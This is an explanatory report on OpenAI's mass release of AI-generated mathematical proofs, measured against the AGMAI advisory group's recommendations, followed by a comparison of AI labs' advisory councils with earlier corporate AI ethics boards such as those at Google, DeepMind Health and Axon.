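### Why Martin Hairer joined

Hairer published his four reasons the day after the launch, in response to what he called a "torrent of misinformation" about the group.

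He began with the poor scholarship of recent AI results, which companies had posted on their own websites with little effort at presentation. He wrote that mathematicians could hardly complain afterwards if they refused to explain how to do better when asked, whether or not the company had asked in good faith.

His second reason was that AI had already changed mathematical research and raised hard questions about who deserves credit for an idea. Mathematicians will settle many of these among themselves, but he saw no sense in refusing on principle to talk to the labs. He also thought a refusal would give OpenAI an easy publicity win by letting it portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites. Finally, Hairer had endorsed the protest statement, which called on AI companies to address the problems urgently. He thought it would be hypocritical to pass up the first chance to set up a channel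 to those companies because he might be criticised.

He conceded that nine people could not represent a profession with such varied and strongly held opinions, and that whatever they recommended would upset a sizeable part of it. He also accepted that the labs could ignore the advice and would try to spin it, using publicity departments far larger than anything the group could put together.

In a comment on the post, Jerome Buzzi raised an objection that Hairer had not covered. He argued that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested "in the slightest". He suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and learn what the new tools can do. Any mathematician on OpenAI's staff could have explained existing standards, such as how to cite earlier work. But employees cannot tell a company what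 the wider profession will accept from a lab that releases hundreds of proofs at once, because the profession had never had to decide.

### The recommendations of September 29

AGMAI asked mathematicians for their views through a form on its website and received more than 600 replies in just over a week. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) reports that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported the group's recommendations. A plurality can be less than half. The respondents also chose to reply, so the survey is a better guide to the views of engaged mathematicians than to those of the whole profession.

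The members began by asking AI labs to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which the wider scientific community cannot use. They offered the rest of their advice only because such testing was already happening.

That advice depends on whether anybody understands the proof. If a mathematician does and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: post the paper, submit it to a journal and give talks about it. AGMAI wrote most of its recommendations for proofs that nobody yet understands. For those, it wanted a lab to do the following:

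1. Search the literature for related ideas and cite them, even if the model found the ideas independently, and have a model rewrite each proof as a conventional paper with a friendly introduction.
2. Deposit the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes, and avoid using the results as marketing.
3. Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost for each result.
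4. Formalise the proofs as far as possible, that is, write them in a language that a computer can check, and clearly state which ones are formalised.
5. Explain how AI came to be used on each problem. For a mass release, also explain how the lab chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.
6. Pay for the work of understanding the results, through existing nonprofit institutions that decide who gets the money.

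The sixth item follows from a principle that AGMAI applied throughout. A lab that publishes proofs nobody understands must take responsibility for getting them understood, but must not direct that work. A lab that both funded and chose the work could steer mathematicians towards whichever results made its model look best.

The list's goals of speed and quality also conflict. AGMAI wanted significant results released "as soon as possible", but a thorough literature search, a readable paper and a formal proof all take time. It therefore allowed labs to publish without a formal proof if waiting for one would cause an unacceptable delay. For citations and writing, it asked labs to do the best their models could and to support mathematicians in doing the rest.

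### The release of October 6

OpenAI published its results a week later. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. OpenAI grouped related papers into families, so one family may contain a main proof and several consequences. Leech and colleagues reported that OpenAI classed 63 percent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases.

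One paper proves part of what the Riemann hypothesis predicts. The hypothesis is about the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs at which it equals zero, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Each input has two coordinates, and under the hypothesis the first, called the real part, is 1/2 for all the important zeros. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below a large number *x* can differ from the standard prediction by at most roughly *x*^(7/8). Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a human who had done this would have won "an instant Fields Medal" (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, The Straits Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times).

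OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that the company had been consulting AGMAI and had "drawn on their advice and public recommendations". AGMAI had already published those recommendations, so outsiders could check how far this was true. The table shows the result for each recommendation as of mid-October.

| AGMAI's recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Refused |
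| Cite related ideas and write readable papers | Partly followed |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Refused for this release |
| Publish prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Partly followed |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Partly followed |
| Report how many problems the model failed to solve | Followed |
| Fund human understanding through independent nonprofits | Followed, nine days after the release |

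### Testing on proprietary models

OpenAI wrote that it needed to keep testing its unreleased models on mathematical and scientific problems to build tools for researchers faster. It also said it wanted to give scientists the best capabilities directly and was working to release the model responsibly.

This is a reason for testing, but it does not quite answer AGMAI. A company that builds tools for mathematicians needs to know how good they are, and an unsolved problem is a convincing test because the model cannot have read the answer. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI attempted about 4,000 problems. The company could have learned that its model was very strong from far fewer. At some point it went from measuring the model to using it to do mathematics on a large scale, while other mathematicians had no access to it.

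Releasing the model would have met much of the objection. According to Matteo Capucci (2026), who welcomed AGMAI's recommendations, the group remarked that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to frontier models. OpenAI may have a reason for delay, since it had found that summer that another unreleased model was approaching its "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. However, it did not cite the danger of release as its reason for continuing the tests.

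### Papers and where to keep them

OpenAI put the manuscripts in a repository under its own account on GitHub, the code-sharing site. It set out procedures for revising and citing papers, and it keeps a public history of changes. This met part of what AGMAI had wanted from a repository, but not the main condition, because OpenAI decides what to add or remove and how to present the papers.

OpenAI more or less acknowledged this, writing that it was still exploring "community-hosted alternatives" that would meet the group's guidelines. A week was not long to find a host for 722 papers, and moving them later would make this a delay rather than a refusal. OpenAI could easily have waited, except that AGMAI had also asked for a prompt release.

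OpenAI promised that future releases would have better citations, explanations and presentation, so it probably did not think the October papers had met the standard AGMAI described. Any mathematician whose idea appears without credit in one of the existing papers will remain uncredited there unless OpenAI revises it.

### Prompts, reasoning and cost

AGMAI had asked for this information about each result. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the 372 problems, and Leech and colleagues found that only those ten had prompts.

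The prompts should have been easy to publish because OpenAI already had them. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that the company produced most of the results by giving a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI may have wanted to keep its methods from competitors, but it does not appear to have explained why it left the prompts out.

The prompts matter because they show how much of the idea came from a person. Suggesting that the model combine two known techniques gives it a large part of the answer, whereas it has to find the whole approach itself if the prompt only states the problem. Readers of the other 362 results cannot tell how much help the model was given.

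OpenAI said that each result used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive consumer service. Leech and colleagues converted this very roughly into $100 to $1,000 per result. However, they noted that OpenAI said the zeta-function proof did not come from the standard procedure, and they inferred that it needed far more computing than average. It is also the proof whose cost many mathematicians would most like to know.

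### Formal proofs

OpenAI wrote many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42 percent of the results, and OpenAI said it would add more as it obtained them. AGMAI had asked for formalisation only "as far as possible", so OpenAI came closer to full compliance than a reader might infer from the percentage.

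The only thing people have to check in a Lean proof is whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem. Suppose the problem is to show that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the person translating it into Lean accidentally limits it to numbers below a million, the computer will accept a correct proof of a much easier statement. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They saw little room for such a mistake in the zeta-function result, because its statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

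Results without a formal proof are at greater risk of error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the papers on theoretical computer science and related fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The warning met AGMAI's request that a lab disclose which proofs a computer had checked.

On October 7, OpenAI withdrew one manuscript with a mistaken sign and two others that depended on it, leaving 719, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). By October 10, Leech and colleagues had also counted 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they considered normal for research at the frontier of mathematics.

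In a mass release, though, errors can spread further because the papers rely on one another. One of the most important results is the model's 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions, a question related to Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so anyone who wants to verify it by hand has to work through three difficult papers without an author who can explain them at a seminar.

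### The failures

OpenAI reported the number of problems it had attempted, which companies seldom do for their own tests. It allows a rough success rate:

372 ÷ 4,000 = 0.093, or about 9 percent

Counting only the roughly 234 problems that OpenAI classed as fully solved lowers the rate to about 6 percent. Leech and colleagues called the results "insanely impressive" but noted that OpenAI had mentioned a rate of 45 percent in an earlier announcement. The two rates could be consistent if the earlier set of problems was smaller or easier.

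The total shows that the model failed, or produced nothing OpenAI wanted to publish, on more than 3,600 problems. Without it, readers would have seen hundreds of successes and might have assumed that the model could solve almost anything. AGMAI had asked specifically about failures on problems of comparable difficulty, but the total doesn't show whether the unsolved problems were harder than the solved ones. Of all OpenAI's disclosures, the total seems most likely to have come from the group's advice, since the company could have celebrated the successes without it. But OpenAI has not credited AGMAI with the decision to disclose it.

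### Money for human understanding

On October 6 OpenAI promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI, but did not give an amount. Nine days later, the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, launched a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. OpenAI pledged $5 million. EconoTimes reported that the foundation would use a proposal process to oversee the awards, which could pay for workshops, conferences and efforts to develop standards for reviewing AI-assisted work.

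This arrangement is close to what AGMAI had described. The group wanted an established nonprofit, rather than the labs or AGMAI itself, to choose the recipients. The Simons Foundation has supported mathematics for decades, including the development of Lean. Anthropic's participation is some evidence that the advice reached a second company, though Anthropic may have joined for its own reasons.

It is unclear whether the amount is enough. OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $7,000 for each of the 719 remaining manuscripts, which might pay for a few weeks of a mathematician's time. The zeta-function paper alone is 199 pages long. Many of the manuscripts will never need a workshop, which leaves more money for the important ones. But the fund is not reserved for OpenAI's results, and the $15 million total includes resources as well as money.

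Some of those resources are AI tools and computing that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide to researchers the foundation supports. These will help people studying proofs by AI, but they may also make the recipients regular users of the two companies' products. The selected researchers would have access that other mathematicians lack, which falls short of the equitable access Capucci described.

### The charge of borrowed legitimacy

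The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) condemned the release the next day. In its *Statements* (2026), AHM accused OpenAI of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the group's central premise, that labs should not test advanced problems on internal models. It called the publication of over 700 files at once "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power", denied that the release advanced mathematics, and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Tao's blog, which had carried AGMAI's launch announcement, published the statement as a guest post (AHM, 2026).

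Considerable evidence supports the charge. OpenAI named AGMAI in the second paragraph of its announcement and wrote that it had drawn on the group's recommendations, but it did not mention that the group had asked it to stop. A few paragraphs later, it defended its continued testing without saying who had made that request. Someone who read only the announcement could reasonably conclude that nine eminent mathematicians approved of the whole project. Hairer had predicted two weeks earlier that companies would try to spin the group's words.

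The charge also goes too far in places. OpenAI never claimed that AGMAI had endorsed the release. It used some of the advice and linked to the recommendations, which include the request to stop in their first paragraph. AHM's statement does not discuss the Lean proofs or the count of attempts, and it came out before OpenAI pledged money to the Simons effort. Those details may not matter to AHM, since it objects to the companies' whole way of producing mathematics.

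AGMAI does not appear to have published a verdict on the October release. Its nine members may have preferred to keep giving private advice rather than grade a company they hoped to influence, or their differing views may have made it hard to agree on a verdict. Either way, the silence let OpenAI continue to cite the group's advice and left journalists, bloggers and critics such as AHM to check whether the company had followed it. AGMAI would have been the obvious body to publish a short list of which recommendations OpenAI had met, because it knew what it had meant by each.

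Other mathematicians were divided. The Straits Times described excitement about faster discovery alongside alarm about peer review, research culture and the value of graduate study. Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met on October 22 and 23, and their position in Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) was much closer to AGMAI's than to AHM's. They favoured partnerships with industry as long as the mathematical community guided the partnerships. They also wanted curated repositories, formal proofs to supplement existing practice, and academic credit for turning an AI-produced proof into readable mathematics. OpenAI's money alone cannot secure that credit, because a young mathematician who spends a year explaining the model's proof needs a hiring committee to count that year as research.

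### November

In November, OpenAI moved closer to AGMAI's advice on one point and further from it on others. Its AI had produced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces inside atomic nuclei and the subject of another Millennium Prize problem. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported on November 12 that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version. They may have checked that the formal statement expresses the right problem, which nobody had yet done for the October results when Leech and colleagues examined them.

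But OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof. AGMAI had asked labs to publish significant results as soon as possible and to have a model write up each proof as a conventional paper. A computer check of the Lean version establishes that the proof is correct, but mathematicians need a readable version to understand why. OpenAI also chose the experts, whereas AGMAI had wanted the work of understanding to be "organic and community led". At a journal, the editor normally picks the reviewers, and the author has no say in the final choice.

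The proof also suggests that the refusal to stop went beyond work already under way in September. OpenAI continued to apply its models to the most famous problems in the field.

Anthropic also released AI-generated mathematics in November. AGMAI addresses its recommendations to any lab whose models significantly affect mathematics, so they apply to Anthropic as much as to OpenAI. Anthropic had joined the Simons effort a month earlier, but it does not appear to have said whether it accepts the other recommendations, including the request to stop.

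## How the councils differ from earlier AI ethics boards

Outsiders had published criticism of how companies handle AI before AGMAI did. Before 2024, several companies had AI ethics boards, which judged their AI work in general on ethical grounds. The boards at DeepMind Health and Axon published five reports between them. A third, at Google, lasted nine days and published nothing. None of the three could overrule its company, so they had no more formal power than the newer councils. But the DeepMind Health and Axon boards publicly assessed their companies, which most of the newer councils have not done.

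### Three earlier boards

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Walker (2019) wrote in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* that the council would consider some of Google's "most complex challenges", such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. Its eight members were to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a report on their discussions. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 Google employees signed a petition to remove her, partly because of her comments about transgender people, according to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*. Another member resigned. On April 4 Google ended the council, which seems never to have met, explaining that it "can't function as we wanted" in the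 current environment.

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought in 2014, founded a health unit in February 2016 and appointed nine unpaid outsiders to review it. The unit's main product, Streams, was a phone app that alerted hospital staff to signs of kidney damage. A London hospital had given DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients to test the app. The reviewers could examine anything the unit did, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report. The first report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2017) covered data protection, security, clinical value and public engagement. The second (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) followed up on those subjects and added the unit's business model and its ties to Google. In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google, and Research Professional News reported that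 the move would end the panel. DeepMind considered the panel too focused on the UK for an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up its board in 2018 to advise on the ethics of AI products for the police. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) says the board's job was "not to formally approve particular products". The board published three reports, on face recognition, licence plate readers and its work in 2020. In spring 2022 its members voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. On June 2 Axon announced a much larger plan, to station such drones in schools and other public places in case of a mass shooting. Nine members resigned four days later in a *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics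 Board Members* (2022). Axon halted the plan, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

### Five points of comparison

| | Earlier boards | Councils that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta convened |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | Whether the company's AI work was ethical | How to do well in one field, such as mental health or government work |
| Members | Academics, lawyers, public figures and police, including some critics | Mostly clinicians, economists, executives and former officials |
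| Publication | Five reports, from two of the three boards | One report, from the Nonprofit Commission |
| Power over decisions | None | None |
| Dissent | Published criticism and public resignations | One known collective objection, made in private |

Earlier boards could ask whether a company should be doing something at all, even when they covered only one field. DeepMind Health's reviewers dealt only with health, and Axon's board only with policing. Only Google's council had a truly general remit, which included military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states, according to *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019). DeepMind Health's reviewers asked how the unit would make money, whether its owners could break its promises, and whether hospitals might be unable to switch to another supplier. Their 12 principles for judging the unit also covered tax and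 pay. Anthropic, by contrast, asked its Public Sector Council to find government uses for Claude, not to decide which ones to refuse.

The earlier boards also included people who were not ethicists or critics. Google chose a philosopher, Luciano Floridi, and a long-standing researcher on AI ethics, Joanna Bryson. It also chose William Burns, a former deputy secretary of state who would have suited Anthropic's Public Sector Council, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company. Her appointment added to worries about the defence industry's influence, according to the South China Morning Post's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board*.

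DeepMind and Axon looked for critics. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote that he wanted reviewers who could be angry and would "yell at us". Axon invited campaigners for civil liberties and racial justice. Most declined, some because they would have had to sign a confidentiality agreement. The newer councils also have a few sceptics. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, for example, had written about the dangers of chatbots for children before she joined OpenAI's Well-Being Council. But nobody on the Public Sector Council came from a civil liberties group, and Meta chose only businesspeople.

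The newer councils differ from the earlier boards most in how their advice becomes public. DeepMind Health's reviewers signed no confidentiality agreement and could talk freely to the press. Axon's board members signed a limited agreement that barred them from discussing products until they were public. With two exceptions, the newer councils' advice has reached the public only through the company's own account of it or, in the case of adult mode, through a newspaper. The exceptions are the Nonprofit Commission, which OpenAI had asked for a report, and AGMAI, which belongs to no company.

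DeepMind also responded publicly to its reviewers, in *Independent Reviewers* (2017) and again the following year. In their second report, the reviewers described what the company had done about their earlier recommendations. None of the newer bodies, including the two that published, has yet produced such a follow-up.

The councils and these earlier boards differ little in formal power, because all of them could only advise. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) found only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule the company on what people may post on Facebook and Instagram.

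Axon gave its board written commitments, called operating principles, which the newer councils are not known to have. Axon promised to give members the information they needed and to involve them at the earliest stage of a new product. The board reported in 2019 that it had received all the information it asked for. At first Axon followed the principles so conscientiously that its presentations left members little time to talk to one another. To free up time, it began sending short videos before the meetings.

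These commitments also gave members clear grounds for leaving. The nine who resigned wrote that they had always known they were "advisory only" and had seen Axon reject their advice before. In 2022, however, Axon bypassed its commitment to consult them. Barry Friedman, a law professor among the nine, accused the company of "jumping over the head of the board". OpenAI briefed its Well-Being Council on adult mode but is not known to have promised any council such a briefing, so members would have no broken promise to cite if it launched a product without consulting them.

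Members of the earlier boards made their dissent public. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, announced on Twitter that he was leaving Google's council in protest at how the company had set it up. The nine members at Axon disclosed the 8–4 vote. Members of the newer Well-Being Council objected to adult mode in private, and no member of any newer council is known to have resigned in protest.

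### Whether the newer councils are weaker

The best evidence that the older model was stronger is Axon's handling of face recognition. In 2019 the board advised the company not to develop products that match faces to names, including for its body cameras. Axon publicly agreed, according to *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board* by the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that provided the board's staff. Axon kept that promise for six years, including three after the mass resignation. In December 2025 it began testing face recognition on police cameras in Edmonton, Canada. Friedman objected that there had not been enough public debate or testing, according to an Associated Press report carried by Sentinel Colorado.

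Anyone could compare Axon's trial with the 2019 advice, and the company's chief executive, Rick Smith, evidently felt he had to explain the change. Smith (2025) wrote in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* that the company had paused in 2019 because the technology was not ready. If Anthropic went against the Public Sector Council's advice, outsiders would not know to ask for an explanation.

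The resigning members also claimed some credit for Axon's decisions to withdraw a tool for collecting social media data and to support laws on licence plate readers. This is their own account, but they wrote it while condemning the company, so they had little reason to flatter it.

Age does not seem to explain why the newer councils have published nothing. Axon's board published its first report 14 months after its first meeting, and DeepMind Health's reviewers published theirs 17 months after the unit was founded. By December 2026, Anthropic's Public Sector Council had existed for 15 months and its Economic Advisory Council for 19. Neither is known to be preparing a report.

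The earlier boards are easy to overrate. The DeepMind Health and Axon boards are well documented because they published, whereas a board that advised privately would have left little to study. Google's council achieved nothing, while the Well-Being Council has at least done modest work on parental controls.

Publishing criticism also did little for DeepMind Health's reviewers on the most important issue, the unit's independence. In June 2018 they urged the unit to separate itself more firmly from Alphabet, Google's parent company, and to find ways of keeping its promises even if its leaders or owners changed their minds. Five months later, DeepMind announced that the Streams team was moving to Google. In *Scaling Streams with Google*, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) presented the move as a milestone and promised that hospitals would keep control of patients' data, but did not mention the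 reviewers.

The panel had already become somewhat less independent by then. Its members agreed in 2018 to give DeepMind at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report. An appointment panel would nominate new reviewers, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say. The reviewers had also proposed being paid £6,157 a year, because the work was becoming too much for volunteers.

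Some critics thought the reviewers had been too gentle from the start. A lawyer the reviewers hired concluded that DeepMind had only processed patients' records on the hospital's behalf, so any breach of data protection law during the tests was the hospital's responsibility. The reviewers then declined to comment further. medConfidential, a medical privacy campaign group, complained that DeepMind accepted no responsibility and that its reviewers seemed happy with that. The data protection regulator agreed with the lawyer about DeepMind's legal role and found that the hospital had broken the law. But an ethics panel could have looked beyond DeepMind's legal responsibility. Although the reviewers had access to DeepMind's staff and systems, they seemed unsure even how it used AI on health data, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

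So the claim holds for what the public can learn from a council. It is much harder to judge for private advice, because there is no way to compare what the Public Sector Council told Anthropic with what Axon's board told Axon. The claim does not fit AGMAI, which is more independent than any of the three earlier boards because no company appoints or pays its members.

### Narrow questions and usable advice

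Defenders of the newer councils can argue that specialists in one subject give advice a company can use, while a general ethics board produces principles. The earlier boards' experience partly supports this. Axon's board could in theory comment on everything the company sold, but its members soon found they had neither the time nor the expertise to do so. They concentrated on AI products and spent more time on face recognition than on anything else.

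Axon's AI ethics board distinguished matching a face to a database of known people from detecting that a face is present, and from recognising that the same unnamed face appears again later in a video. It advised against products that match faces to a database, but supported software that uses the other two methods to blur faces, because police can release footage more easily once bystanders are unrecognisable. This advice was specific enough for an engineer to follow, whereas "use face recognition responsibly" would have left Axon free to do almost anything.

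DeepMind Health also responded best to specific criticism. Security testers hired by the reviewers found 11 weaknesses, ten minor and one medium, and a year later the reviewers reported that the company had addressed them. Public engagement improved too, though the reviewers still objected that DeepMind paid its patient advisers in shop vouchers instead of cash, which was hardest on the poorest. They found "no clarity" on the much broader question of the business model.

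In both cases, though, the advisers had chosen the narrow questions themselves. OpenAI, by contrast, chose philanthropy as the topic for its Nonprofit Commission when the most important question was who would control the company. A precise answer to a minor question may be usable but still fail to address the main danger.

Axon's board argued in its first report against limiting what members could comment on, and it gave a good deal of unrequested advice. Axon's managers had said in early meetings that they could not dictate how the police used their products. The members replied that Axon could design its products to make misuse harder and to leave records for auditors. They also argued that Axon's real customers were the communities being policed, not the police departments that paid. A panel asked only about the error rate of face recognition would have had no reason to raise this argument,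 which the resigning members later credited with leading Axon to set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products.

After the resignations, Axon itself moved to a narrower model. According to Schuett and colleagues, its new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council comments on only some of the company's products, with a focus on ethics and racial equity. Members may well give better advice on those products than the old board could have given on the whole range. But if Axon picks the products, it can leave out the one most likely to cause trouble, such as an armed drone.

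The most useful arrangement would give a council a specific question and the freedom to go beyond it. AGMAI's recommendations come close to this. It gave labs detailed advice on releasing results, but first asked them to stop the testing that produced those results, an option OpenAI had not invited it to consider. OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission also went beyond its question, but its recommendations on control were too vague for anyone to tell whether OpenAI had followed them.

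### Research on designing a board

Schuett and two colleagues wrote their paper in April 2023, a year before Meta announced its advisory group. They examined a board's responsibilities, legal structure, membership, decision-making and resources. They argued from general principles and a handful of existing boards, and did not measure whether any design had reduced harm, so their paper is better at identifying what can go wrong than at proving what works. There does not appear to be a comparable study of the newer councils.

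Schuett and colleagues concluded that for a board's decisions to be binding, it would need to be a separate legal entity with a contract in which the company agreed to follow them. If the company released a model after the board voted against it, the board could not stop the release, but the company would be liable for breach of contract. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept even this arrangement, because it would reduce their power. None of the labs has since adopted it with an advisory council.

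Without a contract, members have to rely on other kinds of pressure. They can publish their view or threaten to resign, and they may find allies among employees or shareholders. All of these depend on someone outside the board learning of the disagreement, so an advisory council that keeps its objections private gives up most of the influence it could have had.

A threat to resign is probably more useful than a resignation, if managers believe it. After nine members of Axon's ethics board resigned, they could no longer threaten to leave or see the company's plans. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

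Schuett and colleagues also warned that managers may hold back bad news or bury it in long documents, so they advised boards to check several sources against each other. Both of the earlier boards that published had ways to do this. DeepMind Health's reviewers could hire anyone without the company's approval and had a budget of £50,000 a year, which they used to pay for legal advice and security tests. Axon employees could raise ethical concerns in confidence with a board member, Tracy Ann Kosa. None of the newer councils is known to have its own budget for investigations or a channel for staff concerns.

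Funding can help a board, but a company that pays directly can also weaken it by threatening to stop. Schuett and colleagues therefore preferred indirect arrangements, such as the trust that Meta funds several years in advance for the Oversight Board. DeepMind paid its panel's costs directly but let the reviewers control the spending. Axon's board published its fees, which were $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it pays the Well-Being Council, so outsiders cannot judge whether payment affects the council.

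Choosing members involves a similar trade-off. Schuett and colleagues thought senior people would find it easier to get information and influence managers, which matters most on a board that can only advise. But they warned that famous members add "glamor" a company can use for publicity. Dolores Huerta's place on the Nonprofit Commission could have served either purpose. Even the most eminent members can do little if they meet only when the company calls them, because they may be unable to respond to an emergency.

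Schuett and colleagues suggested that an external board might work with more than one company, which would let it build expertise and spread its costs. AGMAI resembles this option in that it offers the same advice to any lab. But it has no contract with any of them, so it has some of such a board's independence without the power to bind a company.

### Why the model may have changed

Each earlier company gave some explanation for what happened to its board. Google wrote that it would "find different ways of getting outside opinions". DeepMind cited its expansion abroad. Smith regretted that Axon's board members had left before the company could answer their technical questions, and promised to keep seeking "diverse perspectives". None of the companies argued in these statements for giving advisers a narrower subject or keeping their advice private.

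Axon is also the only one of the three known to have replaced a broad board with a narrower one. OpenAI and Anthropic ran none of these earlier boards. Neither they nor Meta appear to have said that the boards' failures influenced their plans, so any further explanation of why the advisory model changed is inference.

Other companies may have learned from Google's experience that a general ethics board leads to disputes over whose ethics it represents. A psychologist on a mental health council is easier to defend than the head of a partisan think tank on a council about AI and society. Narrower councils have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. People still objected that Meta had chosen only white men and that the Well-Being Council had no specialist in suicide prevention.

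Companies also needed help with particular problems. A company sued by parents over a teenager's death has more use for clinicians than for a philosopher of information. Bryson suggested a related motive before Google ended its council. She did not think the council was just for show, but told KQED, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that companies worried about liability and wanted to show that they had tried to build their products properly. If so, a council on the exact harm in dispute would be better evidence of that effort than a general board. OpenAI mentioned the Well-Being Council in a post about mental health lawsuits, though that does not prove it set up the council for this reason.

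More encouragingly, the general questions may have moved to bodies with real authority. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove most of the company's directors. No earlier ethics board had either power. A company with such a body has less need to ask outside advisers whether its models are safe, and may prefer to consult them on subjects its directors know little about. But neither body regularly publishes criticism of its company, so neither gives the public what Axon's board and DeepMind Health's reviewers did.

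Finally, the labs may have wanted to avoid public criticism. Journalists, regulators and opposing lawyers could use a critical report from a company's own advisers. No company has admitted to this motive, and OpenAI's conduct is mixed evidence for it. OpenAI published nothing about the Well-Being Council's objection to adult mode, but it let the Nonprofit Commission publish its report in full and linked to AGMAI's recommendations, including the one it refused to follow.

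## Whether advice from these councils changes product and safety decisions

Advice from these councils has probably changed some details of products, grants and publications. Nobody outside the companies has shown that it changed a decision about the safety of a frontier model. The councils may have had little influence on such decisions, or the companies may have kept the influential advice secret.

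### Seven councils and six questions

The table gives the answers to the six questions for each council. "Unknown" means that neither the company nor a council member appears to have answered publicly, so a council marked "unknown" could still have excellent access.

| Council | Remit | Who appoints and pays | What members see | When the company consults them | Publication and reply | Objections and departures |
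|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Advisory Group | Technology and product strategy | Meta; unpaid | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing published | No known objection; two became directors, one joined the staff |
| Nonprofit Commission | Future work of OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI; pay unknown | Senior researchers; access to restructuring terms unknown | Before OpenAI set up its grant fund | Full report; short reply that accepted or rejected nothing specific | None known |
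| Economic Advisory Council | AI's effects on work and the economy | Anthropic; at least one member unpaid | Economic assessments; the rest unknown | Unknown | Some members' ideas in an Anthropic article | No known objection; one joined the staff |
| Higher education board | Claude in universities | Anthropic; pay unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing published | None known |
| Public Sector Council | Government uses of AI | Anthropic; pay unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing published | None known |
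| Well-Being Council | Mental health and healthy use | OpenAI; pay unknown | Some unreleased products; access to user data unknown | Before launch, at least for adult mode | OpenAI's summaries only | One known objection; two names gone from the list, one of them now on the staff |
| AGMAI | AI-generated mathematics | Its founding members; unpaid | Apparently some confidential information; extent unknown | After the model had solved the problems, before OpenAI published them | Full recommendations; partial reply | Members may criticise companies publicly; no known departures |

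Every council has a public remit and member list. The companies have said much less about access and timing, which matter more to a council's influence. Meta and Anthropic have not said publicly at what stage of a decision they consult any of their councils. The companies could quickly disclose most of this information without revealing the advice itself.

### Three grades of evidence

A company's own claim that advice had an effect is the weakest evidence. An outside record of the advice and a change that followed it is stronger. The evidence is strongest when the change is also hard to explain any other way, perhaps because it embarrassed the company or because nobody else had asked for it.

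For three councils, the only evidence that their advice had an effect comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI says members of the Well-Being Council helped it choose the first parental controls. Anthropic says its higher education board helped develop three courses. It also published policy ideas from four of its economists, but this does not show that it acted on them.

The evidence of influence is stronger for the Nonprofit Commission, because anyone can check that it recommended an emergency fund for community groups and that OpenAI announced a fund the same month. OpenAI may already have had a fund in mind, so the timing doesn't prove that the commission caused it. OpenAI also shelved adult mode two months after the Well-Being Council objected, but investors, staff and faulty models explain that decision at least as well.

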